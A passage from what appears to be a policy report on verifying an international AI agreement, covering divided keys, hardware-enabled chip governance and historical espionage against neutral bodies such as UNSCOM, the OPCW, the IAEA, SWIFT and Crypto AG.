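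In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a ceremony by several days. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers from travelling, so several of them posted their safe-deposit keys to ICANN's staff, who signed enough material for nine months. This kept the directory working, but it temporarily gave the credentials to the organisation that the rule was meant to restrain. An AI agreement would need an emergency procedure that did not let the custodian collect the shares.

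ICANN's experience shows that strangers from separate organisations can operate a divided key reliably for years. It is weaker evidence of how rival governments would behave, because the key signs public information, so using it reveals nobody's secrets, and all the participants want the internet to work. The quoted rule requires separate organisations but not separate countries, and both sites are in the United States. China would probably not accept that arrangement for its workload logs.

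### Keys that authorise changes to chips

Several parties could also jointly control what AI chips can do. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small security processor. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules and block anything forbidden, such as a training run above a certain size. An attempt to open the case would disable the chip permanently. The rules of this system, called flexHEG, are flexible because the processor accepts new ones if k of n authorised parties have signed them.

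This differs from secret sharing because each party has its own complete signing key and the processor counts the signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025) present the procedure as a short program in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The program hashes the update, ignores signatures from unauthorized parties and repeated signatures from the same party, and accepts the update once it finds k valid ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a supermajority to replace the whole system and a smaller majority to adjust a number within a fixed range.

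An update could also change who may sign in future. Dalrymple, one of the researchers behind the first proposal, calls this "a quorum to change the quorum" in the talk *flexHEG* (2025). That quorum should be at least as large as any other, or a small majority could remove a member and then pass whatever that member had opposed.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that major states would probably insist on a veto over updates. Without one, the other members could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country. They give n − k as the number of votes a state needs to block a rule, where n is the total number of votes and k is the quorum, but the correct number is n − k + 1. With seven votes and a quorum of five, two refusals still leave five in favour, so a state would need three votes. But if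 states have vetoes, the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant member accepts.

Deadlock is more dangerous with chip updates than with data. Aarne and Petrie would make each update expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules. If the parties then failed to agree on a new version, every chip would lock. A state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could withhold its signature and shut down everyone else's. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let some of the parties, or even one, extend the current version.

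A state could abuse that option by agreeing to stricter rules in public and secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. One suggested remedy is to keep each state's signing key in a device that numbers every signature, so that the state cannot approve two conflicting versions of the rules.

| | Keys that open records | Keys that change chips |
|---|---|---|
| If a thief gets enough keys | The thief can read the records, and nobody can undo it | The thief could lift the limits, stop the chips or remove the rightful signers |
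| If the holders cannot agree | The inquiry stalls | The old rules continue or the chips stop |
| Who gains from a high quorum | The owner of the record | States that oppose a new rule |

A low quorum can protect chip owners when each chip needs a regular operating licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough for a licence, so an owner's chips would stop working only if all of those states refused to sign.

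The two kinds of key must stay separate, because a party with enough power over the chips might not need the data keys. It could issue an update that made the security processors copy out their logs. Under Dalrymple's specification, the governing authority could stop a computation, but no update should ever let it read or alter the owner's data without the owner's knowledge. Engineers would have to build this limit into the hardware so that even a unanimous vote could not remove it.

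Baker and colleagues recommend caution with any monitoring device that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. They also describe a system in which a few of the monitored party's own chips, known to the verifier, would issue operating licences while the verifier watched all their communications. The verifier would notice if a hidden data centre requested licences, but could not refuse them. Backup licensing chips in secure locations would protect the monitored party if someone sabotaged the first set. Rivals might find this easier to accept than a shared power to switch off each other's data centres.

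### Secret openings and false records

Two holders who collude can open a record without anyone else knowing. A signature proves that a party approved a chip update, but Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a party did *not* sign something would probably require evidence from every device that contains its key. Proving that a party did not decrypt a record is harder still, because decryption need not leave even a signature. Holders could keep their shares in devices that log each use, but the other parties would have to inspect those devices and trust that no copy of the share existed elsewhere.

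Dividing the key no longer protects a record once it has been decrypted. Anyone who copies the readable log can read it without key shares, even if the shares are later renewed. The holders should therefore send their partial results only to a trusted cluster, encrypted for that cluster. Otherwise, under a 2-of-3 rule, an eavesdropper with the encrypted file and two partial results could also decrypt it.

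A divided key, like a hash, cannot show that a record was true when the equipment captured it. Chips that write their own logs would make records harder to falsify, but Baker and colleagues found that the security features of such chips have a mixed record at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD. If an operator used such a flaw to forge a log before the chip encrypted it, the cluster would decrypt the forged log even if every key holder acted honestly.

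## Past espionage and leaks at international and neutral bodies

Encryption and split keys would limit what a spy inside a custodian of AI compute data could take. Older bodies have held sensitive records with simpler protection, and spies have used or attacked several of them. One of the best-documented cases involves the UN commission that disarmed Iraq in the 1990s.

### UNSCOM in Iraq

The UN Security Council created the Special Commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It had few employees of its own. More than 40 countries lent it weapons specialists, and governments also supplied its aircraft and surveillance equipment, according to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999). "The Red Cross doesn't have chemical weapons experts," UNSCOM's American deputy head, Charles Duelfer,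 told Crossette. UNSCOM had no way to check the people it borrowed and saw little reason to, since their job was to find out what Iraq was hiding.

In 1995 a defector revealed how much Iraq had hidden. The security units that moved the hidden weapons also guarded President Saddam Hussein. The next year Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who headed the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), let inspectors carry scanners to record those units' radio communications. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic devices that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA).

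The first press reports appeared in January 1999. Gellman (1999) wrote in The Washington Post that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had what he considered convincing evidence that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. Annan's spokesman replied that Annan had no evidence that UNSCOM had assisted US intelligence. Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, also denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone or made spying easier (Lippman and Goshko, 1999).

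US officials then confirmed the radio operation in a Washington Post article, which Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. They said the United States had passed on everything relevant to the inspections and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government. Officials also admitted to TIME that the devices had recorded details about possible bombing targets, but said this had helped only moderately.

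They argued in their defence that the intercepts were meant to help the inspectors and that anything else was a bonus. Listening to the units that hid the weapons also meant hearing Saddam's bodyguards, an overlap Ekeus had warned members of the Security Council about in early 1997. The argument is a good justification for starting the operation, because Iraq had concealed an entire biological weapons programme until 1995. It is a weaker one for the 1998 arrangement, under which the United States alone decided what UNSCOM received. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans invited them to NSA headquarters to inspect the raw material.

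A second operation, if it happened as reported, had no such justification. UNSCOM had video cameras at Iraqi weapons plants and research sites, and until 1996 inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. American technicians then built radio relays that sent the pictures straight to Baghdad. Gellman (1999) reported that these technicians worked for US intelligence and hid antennas in the relays to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM had not agreed to this and had no use for the results.

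The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker than the evidence for the radio scanners. Gellman relied on documents and anonymous US government employees. US spokesmen refused to confirm or deny the story, but stopped repeating an earlier assurance that nobody on the UN teams had been an American agent. Ekeus at first thought the story couldn't be true, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. By the time Frontline broadcast *Spying on Saddam* in April 1999, he was calling the operation "a fatal lack of judgment". Butler would say only that the operation would have been wrong if it had happened. Gellman's account is probably right in its main points, given its detail and the carefully limited American response.

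Gellman's sources also said that Washington took the risk because American intelligence agencies did not want their access to Iraqi military communications to depend on a multinational body that might change how it worked. They said officials had considered the danger that discovery would discredit international arms control, but decided that discovery was unlikely. The United States had been one of UNSCOM's strongest supporters, so a government that supports a custodian may still exploit it.

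A third allegation remains unproven. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, claimed that the United States used his team's findings to choose targets when it bombed Iraq that December. He pointed to a barracks that he said nobody outside Iraq knew about until his team found it. Butler doubted the claim because the Pentagon had many other sources.

UNSCOM officials told Crossette that warnings of early inspections had also leaked to Iraq, apparently through Russians, until the commission changed its procedures. With Ekeus's permission, Ritter also took American spy-plane photographs to Israel for analysis. Israel added what it knew about the buildings and in return got to see the pictures. The exchange was authorised, but it rewarded a government hostile to Iraq for helping the inspectors.

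The scandal strengthened the case for replacing UNSCOM, which Russia was already demanding. It did not drive the inspectors out, since Iraq had already broken off cooperation in 1998 and UNSCOM had withdrawn its staff just before the bombing that December.

### The 1999 panel and UNMOVIC

A UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim considered how inspections might resume. Its report, the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999), advised limiting the use of "cost-free" personnel, whose own governments paid them, and employing people directly "wherever operationally possible". This was softer than a ban on loaned experts. Springer pointed out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so they knew how hard such specialists were to find. UNSCOM had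 also achieved a great deal under the old system, supervising or certifying the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions.

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999. China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained (United Nations, 1999). UNMOVIC's organisational plan was stricter about staff than the panel had been (United Nations, 2000).

| | UNSCOM's practice | The panel's advice | UNMOVIC's plan |
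|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid most of them | UN employees wherever possible | UN employees; loaned experts only in special circumstances, with the head's approval |
| Intelligence from governments | Apparently entered at several points, with some exchange | One-way, apart from necessary clarification | One-way, through the head or a single office |
| Equipment | Governments supplied much of it | Independent buying of new monitoring technology | UNMOVIC would obtain it with the help of UN buyers and governments |

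Staff would also come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to take instructions from any government. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's first head, promised to "throw out" anyone he found working for another agency. He said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that UNMOVIC would give its suppliers of intelligence nothing in return, but might have to tell them what interested it. Even this one-way arrangement reveals some information, because suppliers who are asked about a factory learn where the inspectors are looking.

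Blix had not investigated what went wrong at UNSCOM and took his rules mainly from his years at the IAEA. Those rules let him dismiss a disloyal employee, but he still had to find out who was disloyal. Employment contracts also could not stop outsiders from eavesdropping. In 2004 Blix said he suspected that the United States had bugged his office and home before the invasion of Iraq, though he had no proof.

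An AI custodian would be tempted to borrow engineers from AI companies, much as UNSCOM borrowed staff, because it would struggle to match the companies' salaries. UNMOVIC had time to recruit and train its own staff because Iraq did not admit inspectors again until November 2002.

### The OPCW and the 2018 hacking attempt

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, enforces the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Its inspectors visit ordinary chemical companies as well as military sites, because some chemicals used in plastics or pesticides can also go into weapons. The companies worry that a competitor might learn their production methods or the names of their customers.

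The treaty therefore has a confidentiality annex, which lets the OPCW demand only the minimum information it needs, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. During an inspection, the host government can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection's purpose. OPCW's *Section M* (2008) explains that governments can classify the information they submit, and that higher classifications bring stronger protection. A commission handles disputes between a member state and the OPCW over breaches of confidentiality.

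Under the annex, the OPCW is also not liable for breaches by its staff. Its head can discipline an employee and, in a serious case, waive the immunity that would otherwise prevent prosecution. A company whose secret process leaked might see the culprit punished, but could not expect the OPCW to pay for the damage. An AI laboratory could lose far more from a leaked checkpoint and would probably want a better remedy.

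On 13 April 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four Russian military intelligence officers who were preparing to break into the OPCW's networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The officers had equipment for intercepting wireless connections in the boot of a hired car, parked at the hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters. The Dutch expelled the men instead of prosecuting them straight away because they regarded the operation as a military rather than a police matter, according to The Star's *Four men believed to have spied on MH 17 caught in hacking attempt* (2018).

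The evidence against Russia is strong. The Dutch government published the men's diplomatic passports, photographs of the equipment and a receipt for a taxi from near a military intelligence building in Moscow to the airport. The United States later charged the four men over the operation. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies" (DutchNews' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018)).

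At the time, the OPCW was dealing with two cases in which Russia had an interest: the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and an alleged chemical attack by Russia's ally Syria at Douma. The officers had also bought train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory in Spiez did work for the OPCW. They therefore probably wanted the evidence in those cases, not the secrets of chemical companies. An AI custodian might likewise face its most determined attacks while investigating a powerful member, and its outside laboratories would need as much protection as its headquarters.

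The four men were stopped by the Netherlands, with British help, and not by any safeguard at the OPCW. The OPCW (2018) acknowledged that the Netherlands, as its host, was responsible for protecting the headquarters. A weaker security service might not have noticed the car, so a custodian would be more exposed in a country that has one. Protection by the host also does little to reassure a member that fears the host itself.

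The OPCW has also had trouble with people it employed directly. In 2019 an internal engineering assessment that questioned the official account of the Douma attack became public. An investigation for the OPCW concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. Their supporters consider them whistleblowers who exposed the suppression of legitimate doubts, but the OPCW denies any suppression. Hiring staff directly removes a government's formal authority over them, but employees may still release records because they distrust their managers.

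### Leaks and accusations at the IAEA

The IAEA's confidentiality rules bind its staff, but the Agency cannot discipline the governments that receive its reports. In December 2020 it sent members a confidential report saying that Iran planned to install more advanced centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant. Reuters obtained the report almost immediately. Iran's envoy complained that it had appeared in the media before Board members could find it, according to *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info after report leaked* (2020), by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. The Russian envoy called it "yet another" leak and doubted that stricter procedures would help.

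Nobody has shown who leaked the report. Member governments are the most likely source, because many diplomats had access and some wanted to draw attention to Iran's programme, but a staff member could also have done it. The custodian could put a different hidden mark in each government's copy to help trace a leaked document, but this would not identify a diplomat who only described the contents to a journalist.

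Hackers have stolen data from the IAEA at least once. In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details for more than 100 nuclear experts, taken from an old server that the Agency said it had shut down some time before. The theft was minor, and the Agency reported no loss of safeguards data, but it had failed to wipe the server.

Iran made much graver accusations against the IAEA in June 2025, around the time Israel attacked its nuclear sites and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Iranian media published papers that Iran said its agents had taken from Israel. The media claimed the papers showed that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had coordinated closely with Israel and that the agency had given Israel the names of scientists who were later killed. Iranian officials also argued that the agency's reports had prepared the ground for the attack.

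The Agency rejected the accusations. Grossi said that its reports contained no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb and that any attack would be a political decision by governments. This answers the complaint about the reports better than the complaint about the names, because outsiders cannot check what the Agency has told governments in private.

Israel could identify Iran's leading nuclear scientists without the IAEA. A 2007 Security Council sanctions resolution named Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi, and in 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Fakhrizadeh was killed in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi in June 2025. A leak from the IAEA is still possible, but no independent evidence of one has become public.

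In early July 2025, Iran brought into force a law suspending its cooperation with the IAEA. The bombing was probably the main reason, but the unproven accusation of spying gave Iran's parliament a justification. A custodian can therefore lose access over an alleged leak that it cannot disprove, especially if it keeps no log that the accusing government would trust.

### SWIFT and the copy in the United States

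SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that tell banks around the world to make payments. A typical message names the payer, the recipient and the amount. SWIFT used to keep a copy of every message for 124 days at two data centres, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, so that a fire or breakdown at one site would not destroy the records. A payment from Paris to Madrid therefore also left a record in the United States.

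After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain large quantities of SWIFT messages for terrorism investigations. SWIFT complied but negotiated limits. Analysts could search the data only in connection with terrorism, and SWIFT's representatives could watch the searches and stop them. Most European governments and bank customers knew nothing about the programme until American newspapers revealed it in June 2006.

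The facts are not in serious dispute. The Treasury acknowledged the programme and said it had helped to catch terrorists. Jean-Louis Bruguière, a French judge whom the EU asked to examine it, later agreed that it had been useful and that the Americans had respected the limits. Belgium's privacy authority first concluded that SWIFT had broken European data protection law, but cleared the company in 2008. SWIFT itself handed over the data under American law, without any failure of its encryption or guards.

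SWIFT responded by building a data centre in Switzerland. From the beginning of 2010, messages between European countries stayed in the Dutch and Swiss centres. The United States could no longer obtain them by sending an order to SWIFT's American centre, so it had to negotiate with the EU. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July, which took effect on 1 August.

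Under that agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT and a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol must confirm that the request is narrow enough and concerns terrorism before SWIFT supplies any data. Overseers appointed by the EU can block individual searches in Washington, and the Treasury must delete unextracted data within five years. The agreement excludes payments within the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for ordinary euro transfers.

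Europol's checks on the American requests were weak at first. Its data protection supervisors reported in 2011 that it had approved every request, even though the requests were too vague to check properly. Europol also had little incentive to refuse, since the agreement entitled it to ask for leads from the same data. In 2013, press reports based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden claimed that the NSA had also been accessing SWIFT's network directly. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but the European Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in force.

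For AI records, the location of the backup may matter as much as that of the main archive. If the custodian kept its main archive in Geneva and a readable backup in Virginia, a US court order could be enough to obtain the records. An encrypted backup would be safer if the key stayed outside the United States.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries from the 1950s into the 2000s. Many governments bought from it partly because Switzerland was neutral. In 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company through a foundation in Liechtenstein.

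An encryption machine of this type produces a long stream of apparently random characters and combines it with the message. American experts helped design versions whose streams were more predictable than they looked. The machines worked normally and the messages appeared thoroughly scrambled, but American and German codebreakers could read them far faster than a properly secure design would have allowed. Some trusted customers received secure models.

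The BND left the partnership in 1993, and the CIA continued until the company was broken up in 2018. In February 2020, The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the story, based on internal CIA and BND histories. That November, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the central facts. It found that the Swiss intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, and had later used the weaknesses to read foreign messages itself. The service did not tell the government until 2019.

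Some customers had been suspicious much earlier. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who apparently didn't know who secretly owned the company, and held him for nine months. Several countries suspended their contracts after he spoke publicly about the affair. According to the CIA's history, Iran was not among them and soon began buying again. The Soviet Union and China never became customers.

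Crypto AG was not a custodian, since it held no one's records, but its case is relevant because an AI custodian would have to buy its security equipment from a supplier. Crypto AG's customers relied on the company's nationality when they needed to know who owned it and to test the machines independently. Testing might not have been enough, since a well-designed weakness can look like an ordinary design choice. Cankaya's approach, in which each side checks results on its own computers, would be harder to compromise with a hidden weakness than a single machine from a neutral supplier.

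### Five routes to the records

The cases can be sorted by how the information got out, or might have.

| Route | Main example | How certain it is | Missing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconded staff | UNSCOM's radio intercepts | US officials confirmed them | Control by UNSCOM over what its helpers collected and kept |
| Compromised equipment | Crypto AG; UNSCOM's camera relays | An official inquiry confirmed the first; the second rests on documents and unnamed officials | Independent testing of equipment and suppliers |
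| Hacking | The OPCW in 2018 | Strong Dutch evidence, which Russia denies | None is known to have failed, as the host stopped the attempt |
| Leaks by member states | The IAEA's report of December 2020 | The leak is certain, but the culprit is unknown | A way to trace or penalise whoever passes on a report |
| Host-country law | SWIFT | The US and SWIFT acknowledged it | Storage beyond the reach of US orders |

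These routes can overlap. The hidden antennas in Iraq required both a loaned technician and donated equipment, so hiring permanent staff would not have been enough if those staff had still installed government-built relays.

The list is weak evidence of how often custodians lose secrets, because successful spying normally stays hidden. The public learned of the American subpoenas to SWIFT after nearly five years and of the full Crypto AG operation after 50. Operations that began in the 2010s or 2020s may stay secret for decades. Whether the known cases count against neutral custody therefore depends partly on cases that are still unknown.

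The sample is also skewed by country. Three of the cases involve American operations, largely because American officials talk to reporters and American newspapers publish what they learn. China is not the spy in any of the cases, but this may only mean that it keeps its secrets better.

There is also an opposite bias, because journalists do not write about files that stayed secure for decades. Almost none of the accounting entries that the IAEA receives make the news. Some may have been stolen undetected, but most were probably not worth stealing.

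## Whether a neutral custodian reduces the fear of espionage

Spies have obtained records from several neutral bodies. Monitoring records would also face risks if the United States and China exchanged them or kept them at home, so these breaches do not settle whether an AI agreement should use a neutral custodian.

### Arguments for and against a neutral body

Supporters of a neutral custodian expect it to keep raw data away from the rival. Officials in Washington could learn whether a Chinese laboratory had complied, without reading its logs. Supporters also expect findings that a government could not easily dismiss as partisan, which is why Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a permanent secretariat for a treaty with many members. They would create a new organisation instead of giving the IAEA extra work, and model it on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. Harack and colleagues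 suggest that a neutral state might be one of the best places for the computers that examine sensitive files, but take no position on whether an international institution should run the agreement.

China has sometimes preferred international evidence to American intelligence. In the nuclear test-ban negotiations of the 1990s, it resisted letting governments request inspections based on their own satellites and other national means. When it signed the treaty in 1996, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification, including espionage, that infringed its sovereignty. China might therefore accept a secretariat's finding more readily than an American one, but it would also want the secretariat to keep American intelligence out.

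Neutral findings have not always persuaded rivals, however. In 2026 the United States continued to accuse China of a nuclear test after the CTBTO said that its readings could not establish the cause of the tremors. The CTBTO's caution may have carried more weight with third countries. A custodian also needs governments to act on what it reports. Hatt (2001), in *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, drew this lesson from his time as a British commissioner of UNSCOM, which worked less well once the Security Council was visibly divided.

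The main objection is that a central archive would attract spies and might be less well protected than a great power's own secrets. Critics of key escrow made a similar argument in 1997. Harack and colleagues describe a related dilemma, in which an institution must be open enough for its members to trust it but not "too leaky" for sensitive work. They also warn that a neutral data centre would face security problems for which nobody has published a robust solution.

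Storing all the records in one archive does not by itself increase the average loss. Suppose 20 laboratories keep their own records and a rival has a 10% chance of stealing each set in a given year. The rival would steal two sets a year on average. If a single archive held all 20 sets and had the same 10% chance of a break-in, the average would still be two, but the rival would get either all 20 or none. The average rises if the archive is easier to break into than the laboratories or if the rival tries harder, and a rival probably would try harder to steal 20 sets than one.

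A great power might not guard the records better than a neutral custodian. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility. A custodian with one task could keep its archive off the internet, which a large government department cannot easily do. But the custodian would have no intelligence service of its own to warn it of an attack. The OPCW depended on the Dutch for such warnings in 2018.

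Other designs would leave the body with almost nothing worth stealing. In Cankaya's design, the verifier receives only signed hashes. A sample rule in the same draft would have developers deposit a commitment to every checkpoint and its training data with at least one independent governing body. A spy inside that body would learn roughly how often a laboratory saved its models, but not what the models contained. A body that holds one share of a divided key would also be a poor target.

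Giving the custodian less data to hold shifts the risk of espionage to the examination of the files, which somebody still has to carry out when a dispute arises. It also leaves the custodian unable to replace evidence that the monitored party destroys.

### How a rival would obtain a workload log

Suppose that Chinese intelligence wants the log of an American laboratory's latest training run, with the final checkpoint attached.

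Under direct exchange, the American government gives China the log, so China does not have to steal anything. Negotiators could take the checkpoint off the list, but China would still receive everything left on it.

If a neutral archive held readable copies of the monitoring data, Chinese intelligence could recruit an analyst, break into the network, tamper with equipment before delivery or put pressure on the host government, and only one of these would need to work.

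If the log stayed on site, China could attack the laboratory's ordinary network, as it could without any agreement, or exploit the verification equipment. Cankaya considers three ways of exploiting the equipment. A rigged network tap could send data out along its permitted fibre, it could leak signals through the walls, or the verifier could corrupt inspectors and guards. The company's copy of everything sent over the fibre should expose the first method, and sensors would be used to detect stray radio or sound. The company could guard against corruption by insisting on inspection teams whose members have diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

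Cankaya points out that attackers could practise in secret on a replica of the equipment and then use only the methods that worked. The defence assumes that attackers want to stay hidden, but a government that had already decided to leave the arrangement might accept discovery in return for one large theft.

With a divided key, China would need the encrypted log and enough key shares to decrypt it. It could instead wait until the holders lawfully open the log, then attack the trusted cluster. Each place where a holder keeps a share also needs protection.

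Some invented figures help to compare these routes. Assume that each year a rival has a 5% chance of stealing the log from the laboratory itself, whatever the agreement says. Assume also a 10% chance of breaking into a neutral archive, a 10% chance of stealing any one key share and a 1% chance of getting data out of a sealed room on site. If the archive holds a readable copy, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is:

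1 − (0.95 × 0.9) = 14.5%

| Arrangement | Risk that the arrangement adds | Total yearly chance that the rival gets the log |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | The owner's government hands it over | 100% |
| Readable copy in a neutral archive | 10% | 14.5% |
| Log on site, examined in a sealed room | 1% | 6% |
| Encrypted copy in an archive, 3-of-5 key | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Fingerprint only | None | 5% |

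The last two rows understate the total risk because, unlike the third, they leave out the risk of examining a log in a dispute. Even so, the comparison explains much of the disagreement. A neutral archive is far safer than handing the log to the rival, but it carries nearly three times the risk of keeping the log in the laboratory. People will tend to favour the archive if they compare it with New START's exchanges and oppose it if they compare it with storage on site.

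The risk added by a neutral archive also depends on the laboratory's own security. If the rival already had a 50% chance of stealing the log from the laboratory, the archive would raise the total chance of theft only to 55%. Governments might therefore reduce espionage more by protecting their laboratories than by improving the custodian.

### Actual risk and perceived risk

Governments decide whether to sign an agreement based on the risk of espionage they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Crypto AG's customers, for example, trusted a compromised company for decades. Iran treats the IAEA as a channel for passing information to Israel, although no independent evidence of this has become public.

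Britain's experience with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei shows that ten years of inspection may not build enough trust to survive a change in circumstances. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where British staff with security clearances could examine its source code. Harack and colleagues mention the centre as a precedent for letting people study sensitive files in a controlled building. Its oversight board criticised the quality of Huawei's software, but British cyber security officials did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. In 2020 the government nevertheless ordered Huawei's equipment out of the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027, explaining that new American sanctions would change Huawei's supply chain and make the products too hard to check.

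A long period without scandal would not help much either. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the custodian passes records to its rival, and that a leaking custodian has a 10% chance of discovery within five years. After five years without a discovery, the government should still put the chance of a leak at:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

If outside checks raised the chance of discovery to 60%, the same five years without a discovered leak would lower the estimate to about 15%. A custodian therefore earns more trust by making leaks easier to detect than by citing a clean record.

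A government may also be more willing to take part if it can protect its data in an emergency. Harack and colleagues suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with a memory in a neutral data centre. China could then erase its files if soldiers or rioters approached the building, whether or not it trusted the host. A guilty government could use the same right to destroy evidence, so the centre should examine only copies of data that is also stored elsewhere.

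### Conditions for credible neutrality

The country that hosts the custodian can always seize its building by force. In peacetime it can also refuse entry to people and equipment, and monitor signals that leave the site. Harack and colleagues would spread the work over several neutral sites in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close the only one. They doubt that hosting a site would otherwise give a country much power.

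**Immunity of archives.** A treaty can put an organisation's files beyond the reach of courts. The International Criminal Court's agreement on privileges and immunities, for example, protects its premises and archives. Similar terms could prevent a repeat of the American orders to SWIFT, but only in countries that accept them. They also give no protection against a foreign supplier. The Associated Press reported that the court's prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email account in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. A custodian would be safer if it ran its own software and held its own backups.

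The custodian could bar American and Chinese citizens from handling each other's records, but a spy could evade this rule with a false identity. In 2022 Dutch intelligence announced that it had stopped a Russian military intelligence officer who had posed as a Brazilian to obtain an internship at the International Criminal Court.

Honest employees are also a risk because, as Harack and colleagues point out, a person's memory can't be verifiably wiped like a computer's. They still see uses for human assessors, who could fill in while automated tests are being developed, challenge the tests' results, make an overall judgement or step in when a test finds something wrong. In the approach they sketch, each assessor would send out a single yes or no per judgement, perhaps using a flag that both sides could see from outside the building. Afterwards, the assessor might have to accept a ban on working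 for any government or leading AI company for several years. They think the most extreme version, in which assessors live in isolation for years, would be unworkable in most situations.

Limits on how long staff may serve make this harder. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because of its seven-year limit, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If an AI custodian employed 100 analysts under the same limit, at least 14 would leave in an average year, and after 20 years it would have more than 280 former analysts. A longer limit would mean fewer former analysts with secrets to sell, but it would also let a spy on the staff collect information for longer.

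The United States and China pay about 22% and 20% of the UN's regular budget. If an AI custodian used the same shares, either government could cause a crisis by withholding its money during an investigation. Members could pay two years in advance to reduce this risk. Donated computers and unpaid experts would save money but recreate UNSCOM's problem, which was that governments could use the staff and equipment they supplied to spy.

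If only the custodian holds the log of who opened which file, members have to trust it not to edit the log. The software could send every member a signed entry each time a file is opened. A company might learn from an immediate entry that inspectors suspected it, so the custodian could first send a cryptographic commitment to the entry and reveal the details after the inspection. The log would not show whether an analyst had photographed a screen, but it would narrow the list of suspects.

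Cankaya proposes having both sides check the sensors around the sealed rooms and testing the simple optical parts by random sample. A neutral custodian would need separate sets of computers from suppliers that each side trusts, as in the sealed rooms, rather than one set for everyone.

The immunity that protects the custodian from the host country's courts may also protect a dishonest employee. The treaty could require the custodian to waive immunity for anyone accused of stealing records, and members could pay into a fund to compensate the records' owners. A government that ordered a theft could lose its access to findings, but the other members would first have to prove its guilt, which they rarely can.

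### Switzerland, a UN body and WAICO as candidates

Switzerland already hosts many international organisations and gives them inviolable premises and archives. American and Chinese negotiators chose Geneva for their trade talks in May 2025, so both governments accept it at least as a meeting place.

Switzerland's record with secrets is mixed. Crypto AG is the best-known problem. In 2007 the Swiss government also ordered files from a nuclear smuggling investigation destroyed, including weapon designs, after the United States had asked for them. A parliamentary committee later found the destruction disproportionate. The files belonged to a Swiss criminal case and had no international immunity, but the episode shows that a neutral government under pressure may destroy evidence it holds. Immunity also does not stop hackers. In January 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross discovered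 that hackers had broken into servers in Switzerland holding data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people.

Governments may also disagree about whether a custodian is neutral. After Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions over Ukraine in 2022, Russia said Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow. China might reach the same conclusion if Switzerland joined sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan. Switzerland is therefore a plausible site for an archive of fingerprints or encrypted files if most of the key is held elsewhere.

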